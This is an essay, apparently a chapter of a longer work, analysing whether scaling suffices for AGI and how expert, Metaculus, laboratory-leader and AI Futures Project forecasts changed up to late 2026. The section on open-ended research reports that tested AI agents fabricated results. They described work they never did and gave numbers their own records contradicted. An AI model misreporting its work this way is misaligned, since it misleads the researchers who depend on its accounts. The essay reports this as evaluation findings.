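Much of the gain from reinforcement learning came from making long chains of thought useful. Ord compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with Sonnet 3.6, the non-reasoning model it probably came from. When both wrote the same number of tokens, the reasoning model did only slightly better. But it could make good use of about 30 times as many tokens, which improved its score much more.

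A laboratory pays for pretraining once but for inference every time someone asks a question. Training Sonnet 3.7 may have cost Anthropic little extra, but answers 30 times as long cost about 30 times as much to produce. Ord argues that the progress from longer answers is of a different kind, because the model gets more time to solve a problem without becoming more intelligent.

The gains from adding inference compute also run out. Scores often climb from 20% to 80% with 100 times more compute, but some models level off sooner. o3 had already solved three-quarters of Chollet's ARC puzzles, so it gained only 12 percentage points from 172 times more compute.

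Epoch AI agrees with Ord that when a model can already solve a task by thinking for longer, extra inference is usually the cheaper way to improve its results. But reinforcement learning also lets a model do things that no amount of extra thinking made possible before. Epoch AI adds that the price of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly, so an answer that is too expensive today may soon be affordable, though the most difficult answers at any given time will still be expensive.

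### Compute growth in 2026

The supply of chips is growing more slowly than the largest training runs have grown. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If training runs kept growing fivefold a year while chip sales grew 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of the world's new chips would have to double every year. It can double for a few years, but not for the eight years that Ord's millionfold increase would take.

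Capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) has grown faster. Epoch AI estimated in November that this capacity had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, mostly because newer chips suit the work better, and expected the growth to slow. If the same rate continued and the number of users didn't change, each user could use 100 times more inference after three years, enough for a large improvement on many tests. But if the models are useful, the number of users will grow, and some of the added capacity will go to serving new customers instead of to longer thinking.

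### Whether reasoning models were a new idea

Reasoning models combine a large language model with reinforcement learning, and neither was new in 2024. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning on an enormous scale for Dota 2 in 2019, and in 2020 Brown and colleagues suggested adding it to GPT-3. OpenAI still took four more years to release o1. A shortage of computing power can't be the whole explanation, since Sutskever remarked that the work on o1's reasoning was not especially heavy on compute.

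Earlier models may have been too weak for the method. If a model never reaches the right answer, every attempt gets the same grade and the model learns nothing. Pretraining makes the model good enough to succeed some of the time. If this explanation is right, scale made an old idea useful, as Legg and Sutskever each expected when they held the weak scaling hypothesis.

Whether this history supports the scaling hypothesis depends on how someone words it:

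| Claim | Do reasoning models fit it? | The evidence since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger text predictors will be enough | No | Returns probably fell, and laboratories added other methods before anyone could find out |
| Methods known by 2020 will be enough | Yes, if combining them does not count as a new method | Progress continued, but it has not reached undisputed AGI |
| Any goal on which a network can keep improving will be enough, given compute and broad data | Yes | Consistent, but almost no result could contradict it |
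| Compute is necessary, but so are further ideas | Yes, as one of those ideas | Consistent, but nobody knows how many ideas are left |

The loss curves of 2020 supported the first claim most directly, but it now looks the weakest. The third is close to Amodei's "Big Blob of Compute". Its believers can count every successful new training objective as more scale, so a discovery that no forecaster predicted doesn't have to count against the claim. For estimating a date, how long such discoveries take matters more than whether they are called scale. The interval between GPT-3 and o1 was short enough that progress seemed continuous, but extrapolating text-prediction loss could not have predicted how long that interval would be.

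### Sutskever's return to research

Sutskever, who had argued for large networks in 2014 and for a large data centre in 2017, told Patel that the "age of scaling" had lasted from about 2020 to 2025 and was ending. Companies had liked scaling because it was a low-risk investment in which they knew that more compute and data would bring some return. By 2025 computers were so large that he did not believe another hundredfold increase would transform everything. He thought researchers would have to go back to trying many different ideas, "just with big computers".

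Sutskever's main reason was that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". They do very well on difficult tests but make strange mistakes in ordinary use. For example, a model that fixes one bug may introduce another, then bring the first one back when asked to fix the second. He compared such a model to a student who becomes one of the best competitive programmers after practising for 10,000 hours. Most people would expect a student who did very well after only 100 hours to have a better career. He also suspected that companies design their reinforcement learning problems to resemble the public tests, which would raise the models' scores more than their ability.

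Evolution could explain why people learn to see or walk so easily, since their ancestors did both for millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming from few examples, and neither existed for most of human history. Sutskever concluded that people have a better general method of learning, and that a machine could have one too. He expected a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years.

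According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that scaling would continue to bring improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing.

His position suits his company, Safe Superintelligence, which had raised $3 billion, much less than its largest rivals, and so has a better chance if ideas matter more than compute. His earlier view suited him just as well in 2017, when he was asking Musk to pay for more hardware. Having a motive doesn't make him wrong, but his change of mind is weaker evidence than it would be from someone with nothing to gain. He also declined to say what the missing principle was, so his claim is hard to assess.

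### Sutton's and LeCun's objections

In Patel's *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end* (2025), Sutton argued that language models learn what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. An animal acts, sees the result and adjusts, but a language model in use does not change its parameters when something unexpected happens. Sutton also thought that language models have no real goal, and that without a goal no action is better than any other.

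Richard Sutton accepted that language models use massive computation, but only "up to the limits of the Internet". He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another case of "The Bitter Lesson".

Patel replied that pretraining could provide the starting point and a model could learn the rest from experience. Sutton answered that nothing prevents this in principle, but that researchers who start with human knowledge have always become attached to it and lost to more scalable methods. AlphaGo is a partial exception, since it succeeded after starting from human games, but AlphaGo Zero then did better without them. Part of Sutton's complaint doesn't apply to reasoning models, because their training gives them a goal and a signal of whether they have reached it. His objection that models don't learn continuously while in use still applies.

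Yann LeCun, whose convolutional networks led to AlexNet, is also sceptical of language models. According to Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), he thinks deep learning may lead to the first AGI but language models will not. His dispute with believers in scale is therefore about which network to enlarge and what to train it on. Marcus's proposal to add symbolic programs departs further from their position.

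### Amodei's reply

In his interview with Patel in February 2026, Amodei said that reinforcement learning was scaling just as pretraining had. He said that a model's score on contest mathematics rises by about the same amount each time a laboratory trains it ten times as long, and that Anthropic had seen the same pattern in a wide variety of other tasks.

Ord's charts show the same pattern, but he and Amodei draw different conclusions from it. A straight line on a logarithmic axis means that each improvement costs ten times as much as the last one of the same size. Amodei emphasised that the line had not bent, while Ord emphasised that laboratories will soon be unable to pay for the next improvement, even if the scaling law still holds.

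Amodei answered the complaint about generalisation by drawing on his experience at OpenAI. GPT-1 was trained mostly on fiction and did not do well on other kinds of writing. Abilities began to carry over from one task to another only with GPT-2, which was trained on a broad sample of web pages. When given a list of house sizes and prices, a model continued the pattern, roughly performing a statistical calculation that nobody had taught it. Amodei expected reinforcement learning to start generalising too, as laboratories extended it from contest mathematics to programming and then to many other tasks.

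He admitted that models need far more data than people and called this a puzzle, but guessed that it would not matter. A person starts with a brain shaped by evolution, whereas a network starts with random numbers, so pretraining may be something between evolution and an individual's learning. Once trained, a model learns quickly from what is in its prompt. Sutskever's point about mathematics is a good reply to the comparison with evolution, since evolution did not prepare anyone for algebra. It is a weaker reply to the claim that trained models learn quickly, because an employer cares whether the finished system can learn the job and may not care how much data it took to build.

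Amodei was 90% confident that within ten years there would be a "country of geniuses in a data center". Apart from wars and similar disruptions, his remaining doubt was about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel. He said that models already applied much of what they learned from checkable tasks to tasks that are harder to check.

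### What most researchers thought

In early 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 participants, 67% of them from universities. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling would produce AGI. The question was about "scaling up current AI approaches" in general, not only language models. More than 60% thought that a system approaching human reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules.

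The 76% may not represent all 475 participants, because they chose which topics to answer questions about. Only 31% answered the questions about AI with a physical body, and AAAI (2025) warned that these respondents had selected themselves. People who develop the largest models were also a small minority, though they have the most to gain from optimism.

The result is strong evidence that the strong scaling hypothesis had not become the consensus by 2025. It is much weaker evidence about when respondents expected AGI, because someone who expected one more important idea to arrive in 2028 would also have answered "unlikely". Respondents may also have differed on whether the first reasoning models, then only a few months old, counted as a current approach.

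### How long a new paradigm would take

Scott Alexander similarly argued in his Astral Codex Ten essay that needing a new paradigm wouldn't mean AGI is far away. Many people infer that it must be, because they think language models can't become AGI. His estimate relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, and he dated modern deep learning to 2010.

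Written as a formula, the chance that the next discovery of the same importance arrives within *t* years is *t* ÷ (*t* + *a*), where *a* is the number of years since the last one. This is Davidson's formula without the term for how hard the problem seemed at the start. It gives these waits:

| Missing discovery | 25% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| As important as the transformer | 3 years | 9 years | 81 years |
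| As important as deep learning | 5 years | 16 years | 144 years |

Alexander used the first two columns, which support his conclusion that someone who thinks AGI requires a new paradigm should still take seriously the possibility of AGI within five years. The last column follows from the same rule and supports his opponents almost as well. A forecaster who thinks AGI requires one more discovery has to allow for a wait of several generations, or longer if it requires two. Alexander expected the real wait to be shorter than the rule implies, because the number of researchers has grown so fast and AI will soon help them.

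He also argued that new paradigms usually arrive when an old one stops turning compute into results. Until then, laboratories have no reason to risk trying something new. Once progress slows, they will test the many proposals they already have, and scaling will continue from where it stopped. Reasoning models fit this account well, since they arrived when the returns from pretraining were probably falling. The history of neural networks after the 1980s is a poor fit, because researchers had to wait more than 20 years for enough data and computing power. A laboratory in 2026, however, would already have both.

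### Mathematical proofs and open-ended research

By late 2026 AI was solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported that month. Zvi Mowshowitz's "New Math from OpenAI" says that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The same day OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the answers to very hard problems. Scott Aaronson had guessed in 2009 that superintelligent AI was a few thousand years away. His post "The Mathocalypse" quotes Dana Moshkovitz, an expert who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

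Another proof that month is especially hard to reconcile with the view that language models only imitate people. OpenAI's system established how fast the number of steps needed to multiply two large grids of numbers must grow with the size of the grids. Andreas Maier reported that the exponent is 9/4, whereas many researchers had expected 2. A model that only repeated experts' views would have been more likely to argue for 2.

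Sutton had already made an exception for mathematics. When Patel brought up AI's gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton replied that proofs are a matter of computation, while a system has to learn about the physical world from experience. The proofs therefore count against Sutskever's broad claim about generalisation more than against Sutton's. They also can't settle whether scale was enough, because they don't show how much of the improvement came from pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer thinking or some unpublished method.

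*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that there is a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. The claim about open-ended tasks relies on tests like the one in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). Kapoor and his collaborators took the central questions of two unpublished papers, gave each to an AI agent for six days, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results.

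Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of an article from *Nature*, gives the details. The agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 of computing for each paper. Its two tasks were to find a way to control a chatbot's personality precisely and to design a fault detector for a type of neural network. The agent ran hundreds of experiments without human help and caught some of its own fabrications. But it settled on a hypothesis too early, did not go back when a method failed, and left much of its time and computing unused. The authors gave its papers 2 and 1 out of 6.

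Other tests from the autumn of 2026 had similar results:

- Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine leading agents write 135 follow-ups to scientific papers. None met all the conditions set by scientists at American national laboratories, and 114 failed a check of their integrity, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that its own records contradicted.
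- Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement.
- OpenAI reported that its agents could finish 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks to do with inference, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

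These results are good evidence for a gap, and it is where Amodei still had doubts. But whether an answer can be checked does not fully explain the gap. Owen and Bye's agents could measure exactly how well each of their methods worked, and they still failed to find a good one. A proof checker can test an argument quickly and with very little computation, while every new training method needs an experiment, so the time and computation each check takes may matter as much as whether a check exists.

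It is also too early to say that the gap is growing. Researchers have measured progress on checkable tasks for years, but Kapoor and his collaborators tested one system on two papers. Some experts told *Nature* that better software around the model would have fixed part of the problem. Kapoor's team plans to repeat the tests regularly with newer models.

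## Whether forecasts became narrower or only earlier

The forecasts of ordinary AI researchers hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. In 2016, their combined answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061. HLMI means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the summer of 2022, two years after GPT-3, the date was 2060. By October 2023, about 15 months later, OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the date had moved to 2047, with a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027.

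### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

Grace and colleagues asked the same question in 2022 and 2023, so new wording can't explain the change. They had 2,778 respondents in 2023, up from 738, and recruited them from six conferences and journals instead of two. But people from the added venues gave similar answers to the rest, and chance is unlikely to explain so large a change. The forecast date for automating every occupation also moved earlier, from 2164 to 2116. Between 2016 and 2022 it had moved later, from 2136 to 2164.

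Grace and colleagues got a similar result when they asked, as Hanson had, how much of the distance to human-level performance respondents' own fields had covered during their careers. The median answer in 2023 implied that the rest would take 19 years at the same pace, compared with about 36 years in 2016.

Forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, respondents gave earlier dates than in 2022 for 21 and later dates for 11, and the average date moved by only one year. If people already expect a task within a few years, its date can't move much earlier, but that doesn't explain why respondents gave later dates than in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks from that year's survey. Some of the 13-year shift may therefore reflect a new general impression of AI more than judgments about what it could soon do.

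### Whether the researchers became surer

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) includes more of the raw answers from 2023, so they can be compared with those from 2016. The table shows median waits in years, among respondents who named a date for each probability. The middle row for each milestone shows the wait that would have remained in 2023 if the 2016 dates had not changed.

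| Milestone | Answers | Wait until 10% | Wait until 50% | Wait until 90% | 10% to 90% range | 90% wait ÷ 10% wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2016 | 15 | 40 | 100 | 85 | 6.7 |
| HLMI | 2016 dates, seen from 2023 | 8 | 33 | 93 | 85 | 11.6 |
| HLMI | 2023 | 5 | 20 | 50 | 45 | 10 |
| Every occupation | 2016 | 50 | 90 | 200 | 150 | 4 |
| Every occupation | 2016 dates, seen from 2023 | 43 | 83 | 193 | 150 | 4.5 |
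| Every occupation | 2023 | 40 | 70 | 100 | 60 | 2.5 |

The range for HLMI fell by almost half. All three waits also shrank by similar proportions, between 38% and 46%, compared with what they would have been if the forecast dates had not changed. When every wait shrinks in proportion, the range in years shrinks too, so the narrower range may not reflect a large gain in confidence.

The ratio of the waits corrects for this but has the opposite flaw, because it rises as the early date approaches even if a forecaster keeps the same dates. Here, unchanged dates would have raised it from 6.7 to 11.6. The 2023 ratio was 10, only slightly lower, so the HLMI forecast became much earlier but, in relative terms, hardly narrower.

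The forecast for every occupation became narrower by both measures, because the late date moved much more than the early one. People may have become more confident, but the narrowing may also come partly from their preference for round numbers, since a median can jump from 200 to 100 when only a few people change their answers.

Evidence that moves a forecast later can also widen it. A member of the AI Futures Project told a reader that new data should usually make the group more confident, but that evidence against short timelines might make it less confident. The uncertainty then spreads over more years, partly because computing power and the number of researchers will grow more slowly later.

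### Metaculus

Anyone can enter a prediction on the forecasting site Metaculus and revise it at any time, so its record shows swings that occasional surveys miss. One question is about when "weakly general" AI, a single system that can pass four tests, will arrive. In early 2020 the forecast was about 2051. By August, after the release of GPT-3, it had dropped to 2032, but by October 2021 it had risen to 2047. It fell to 2036 in the spring of 2022 and to January 2026 the following year, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. By October 2025 it had moved later, to August 2027.

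The harder question, Barnett's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), also requires skill with robots. In 2020 the median forecast was about 50 years away. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours reports that the median was July 2031 at the start of 2025 and November 2033 a year later. During 2025, many people lost hope that training reasoning models on checkable problems would make them good at everything else.

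Opinion reversed in early February 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI released much better programming models on the same day and 80,000 Hours wrote that experts were shortening their timelines again. A copy of the Metaculus page that Longterm Wiki saved on 26 February gives April 2033, only seven months earlier than in January, so the crowd's forecast had moved much less than opinion had. 80,000 Hours suspected that opinion had overshot in both directions, while the models had become a little more useful every month.

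### *AI 2027* and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described in detail how AI might automate its own development in 2027 and soon become superintelligent. The group chose 2027 because they considered it the most likely single year, though their medians were later. In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the group had delayed its forecast, but the newspapers compared the old most likely year with a new median, which made the delay look longer than it was.

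AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the medians of two of the authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland:

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
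| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland roughly reconstructed the first two dates from probabilities that Kokotajlo had entered on Metaculus. The November 2020 date is for a "point of no return", which might come before AGI. Even so, Kokotajlo's largest change came in 2020, the year of the scaling laws and GPT-3. Lifland changed his mind mostly between 2021 and 2024, and one of his reasons in 2022 was that he had badly underestimated progress on two tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

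During 2026 the group moved earlier again. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the AI Futures Project began to rely mainly on how much AI speeds programmers up. Its simplest version of this method assumes that the added speed grows exponentially:

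months to wait = doubling time × log₂[(speed-up needed − 1) ÷ (speed-up today − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated that AI already doubled programmers' speed, that the added speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponded to a 20-fold speed-up. These estimates put the automated coder 5 × log₂(19), or about 21, months away, in May 2028. If AI currently made programmers only 4% faster, which he considered roughly a lower limit, the wait would be about 44 months, until April 2030. A 25-fold difference in the current added speed therefore changes the date by less than two years, just as large errors about the brain's computing power barely moved Kurzweil's dates. Any forecast that extends an exponential trend gives a similarly narrow range of dates, but only for someone who is sure that the trend will continue.

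The group said in August that it was somewhat more confident, but less than three months later it was greatly surprised. METR, an organisation that measures AI's abilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November.

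They now expected an AI that could replace a company's human researchers in 2027, and gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. They assumed in both forecasts that nobody would deliberately slow development. METR's estimate was uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. But if the estimate is roughly right, the August forecast was too narrow as well as too late.

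### Laboratory leaders

In early 2025 Demis Hassabis thought AGI was probably three to five years away, or 2028 to 2030. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that he now expects it in two to three years, or 2028 to 2029. The wait is shorter mostly because time has passed. The early end of his range has barely moved, and the late end is only about a year sooner.

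In November 2026, Shane Legg was far more confident that AGI would arrive soon than his 2011 forecast implied. He gave "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that people typically can, a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg. His 2011 forecast was also centred on about 2028, but the log-normal curve that fits his 2011 description gives a 50% chance of AGI by November 2026 and a 57% chance by the end of 2027. Someone who still used that curve in November 2026, and believed that AGI had not yet arrived, would have given it only a 14% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. However, "minimal AGI" may be an easier milestone than the AGI he forecast in 2011.

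Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt defined this milestone more precisely and gave it about a 6% chance of being reached by then. Statements like Anthropic's and Hassabis's usually don't include the years by which the forecaster sees a 10% or a 90% chance of arrival. A range of two to three years may cover every date a leader considers possible or only the most likely ones, so it is hard to tell from a narrow range how certain the leader is.

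### The expert panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with the best records in forecasting contests). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports its survey from April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

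The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen before 2100 moves the median to about 2057, because an overall chance of 50% is a conditional chance of 62.5% (50/80), halfway between 50% and 75%. The overall 90% date is after 2100, since the chance by then is only 80%.

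Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of arrival before 2100, with a median date of 2047 if it does arrive by then, which implies a little over 40% by 2050. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given a similar milestone a 20.5% chance by 2050 and 75% by 2100. The chance for 2050 roughly doubled while the chance for 2100 hardly changed, so the forecasts mostly moved to earlier dates within the century.

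Predictions also rose among the 264 experts and superforecasters on the panel who answered twice, in the summer of 2025 and in spring 2026. They predicted AI's importance by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 a technology of the century. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the same people answered both times, a change in respondents can't explain these increases.

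### The forecasts compared

This table shows how many years after each forecast the milestone was expected. The forecasts use different milestones, so comparing forecasts by the same person or from the same survey series is safer than comparing groups.

| Group | Forecast | Wait until 10% | Wait until 50% | Wait until 90% | 10% to 90% range | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory leaders | Legg, 2011 | 7 | 17 | 39 | 32 | 5.6 |
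| | Legg, November 2026, minimal AGI | – | About 1 or less | – | – | – |
| | Hassabis, 2026 | – | 2–3, no probability given | – | – | – |
| Forecasters | Cotra, 2020 | 11 | 32 | Over 80 | Over 69 | Over 7 |
| | Irpan, 2020 | 15 | 25 | 50 | 35 | 3.3 |
| | Irpan, 2024 | 4 | 21 | 46 | 42 | 11.5 |
| | Ord, 2026 | 3 | 12 | 100 | 97 | 33 |
| | Metaculus, February 2026 | – | 7 | – | – | – |
| | Kokotajlo, before November 2026 | 1 | 4 | Over 24 | Over 23 | Over 20 |
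| | AI Futures Project, November 2026 | – | About 1 | – | – | – |
| Surveyed researchers and experts | Most-cited AI researchers, 2012–13 | 12 | 38 | 58 | 46 | 5 |
| | HLMI, 2016 | 15 | 40 | 100 | 85 | 6.7 |
| | HLMI, 2023 | 5 | 20 | 50 | 45 | 10 |
| | Every occupation, 2023 | 40 | 70 | 100 | 60 | 2.5 |
| | Expert panel, 2026 | Under 13 | About 31 | Over 74 | Over 61 | Over 5 |

Most recent forecasts are no narrower than Legg's from 2011 or those Müller and Bostrom collected in 2012 and 2013. The early and middle dates have moved much closer to the present, but most forecasters still give at least a 10% chance that AGI is several decades away. The largest ratios of late to early waits exaggerate the spread somewhat, because when a forecaster's 10% date is only a year or two away, almost any later date looks distant by comparison.

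80,000 Hours describes 2028 to 2032 as make-or-break. Until then, AI companies can grow quickly by taking chips, electricity and technical staff from other uses. If the trends continue, by 2032 AI will use so much of each that it can only grow more slowly. Someone who accepts this argument believes in scaling only partially, and should give AGI a good chance of arriving within a few years and spread the rest of the probability over a much longer period.

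### Disagreement between people

Individuals have also continued to disagree. In 2023, the middle 70% of answers for when there would be a 50% chance of HLMI ranged from 7 to 50 years away. For automating every occupation, the range was 20 to 200 years. If the HLMI answers follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the middle half ranged from about 10 to 35 years, compared with 29 to 69 years in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2011 survey. By this estimate, the range was narrower in years in 2023 but wider relative to the length of the wait.

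Adamczewski combined the answers about tasks and occupations and found that the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%. For occupations alone, the chances given for 2080 and 2100 cluster near zero and near 100%. The average reaches 50% at a date between the two groups' forecasts, which both groups think is clearly wrong.

In 2025, experts disagreed just as much about a more specific question, whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a survey in which a quarter of them put the chance at 81% or more and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

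Some differences between forecasts have shrunk. Sceptics such as Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun used to put human-level AI decades away, if they expected it at all. By early 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, they thought it was about ten years away. Forecasts that put it centuries away, like those of Hanson and Aaronson around 2010, have become rarer.

But the groups' median forecasts have moved apart. In 2011–13 the median was 17 years away for Legg, 28 for people at AGI conferences and 38 for the most-cited researchers. In 2026 it was about a year away for Legg and the AI Futures Project, 7 for Metaculus and about 31 for the expert panel. The longest median was about twice the shortest in 2011–13 and about 30 times the shortest in 2026, though differences between the milestones account for some of this.

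### Definitions, wording and averages

The way a question describes AGI can affect the forecast more than events since 2010 have. In the 2023 survey, the date for automating every occupation was 69 years later than the date for automating every task, a gap about five times as large as the 13-year shift for HLMI. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the survey and found that seven reported at least one of these dates. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. Readers therefore mostly saw the earlier forecast, which made researchers seem more certain that AGI was near.

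Adamczewski preferred to combine the two questions, which gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He also took the median of people's probabilities for each year instead of their average, though he had very little confidence that this was the better choice. The median produced a narrower curve in all his comparisons, because averaging includes the disagreement between people in the width of the forecast. A newspaper could therefore report that the experts had become surer when only the method of calculation had changed.

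The wording of the expert panel's questions has also caused problems. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* criticises an earlier question that made people choose among slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. The institute had asked what share of the panel would later choose each scenario, but it reported the answers as the chances of each scenario happening, an error it then corrected. The 2026 question about AGI also asks about the panel's future opinion, and the panel may be slow to agree.

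None of this explains the 2023 change in the HLMI forecast, because Grace and colleagues kept the same question and averaging method.

### Who answers and who they know

A forecast can change because different people take part. When the Metaculus date for weakly general AI fell by six years in the spring of 2022, the number of forecasters rose by about a fifth within days. Some of the newcomers may have joined because new results had alarmed them. The site showed a single median, so nobody could tell how much of the change came from newcomers rather than from people who had changed their minds.

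Selection can also make a group look unusually certain. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040. Epoch AI describes them as mostly junior AI professionals with views common among people who work on AI safety. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the respondents' median predictions for 2025 were about right on AI's test scores, too low for companies' revenue and too high for public concern about AI.

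*On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, an essay from April 2025, offers a social explanation. It describes the people who predict AGI soon as an insular subculture, "a group of people just saying increasingly small numbers to each other". Some direct evidence supports this. When Lifland moved his median from 2038 to 2035 in 2024, he thought it was partly because he had spent a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. His forecast and Kokotajlo's were 31 years apart in 2021 but only three years apart by April 2025, after they had worked on the same scenario.

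Some forecasts also moved later. Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028 in early 2025, mainly because of an argument that Lifland and a colleague had developed, and both Kokotajlo and Lifland moved to later dates over the rest of that year. Social influence can make people's forecasts more alike whether they move earlier or later, which would narrow the disagreement without making any of the forecasts more accurate. It is a weaker explanation for the 2023 change among nearly 2,800 researchers, most of whom were not in Kokotajlo and Lifland's circle.

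### Commercial interest

Laboratory leaders have a reason to predict AGI soon, because they are asking investors for enormous sums. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Leaders had expected slightly faster progress than occurred. AI researchers had expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters and the public had expected even less. Todd found that what leaders expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

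This suggests that leaders exaggerate, but that other people's forecasts were less accurate. Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he had an interest in the result, though he also reported that his own forecasts had underestimated the pace of progress. The comparison covers near-term abilities, and nobody knows whether leaders are equally accurate about AGI. If AGI takes one to three times as long as they say, Hassabis's forecast of two to three years becomes two to nine.

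The expert panel's forecasts have also been too slow. In spring 2026 the panel predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete programming tasks of about three and a half hours with 80% reliability. METR measured just over three hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Superforecasters expected more from AI in 2026 than in 2025, and commercial interest doesn't explain this, because they have no AI model to sell.

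### Assumptions about history

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that people disagree about AI's future mostly because of their beliefs on three questions that technical knowledge cannot settle: whether intelligence has to be biological, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and whether technical progress as a whole is exponential, steady or slowing down. On the third question, Kurzweil believed that each technology levels off and a new one takes over, so overall progress keeps accelerating. His critic Theodore Modis expected progress itself to level off. Modis had also predicted that internet use would settle at around 72% of people, but in the United States it has passed 90%.

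Survey results may reflect such beliefs. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's argument and relied on expert opinion instead. But about 68% of the respondents to his survey with Müller came from conferences that the two had organised, and many may have already held Kurzweil's view. Fisher and Severini conclude that the survey made an assumption about history look like independent scientific evidence.

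This explains well why people with the same technical knowledge give very different dates, but it explains changes over time less well. Researchers probably didn't revise their views on biology or the history of technology between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, but they did see what ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do. Superforecasters, Metaculus users and sceptics such as LeCun also moved to earlier dates, although they started from different assumptions.

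Fisher and Severini also warn that the belief can reinforce itself. Companies and governments that expect AGI soon will compete to build it first. If scale is enough, the money they spend on chips brings the date forward, so a forecast can help make itself true. If an important idea is missing, the money may pay for a wider search, but it can't guarantee that anyone will find the idea by a particular year.
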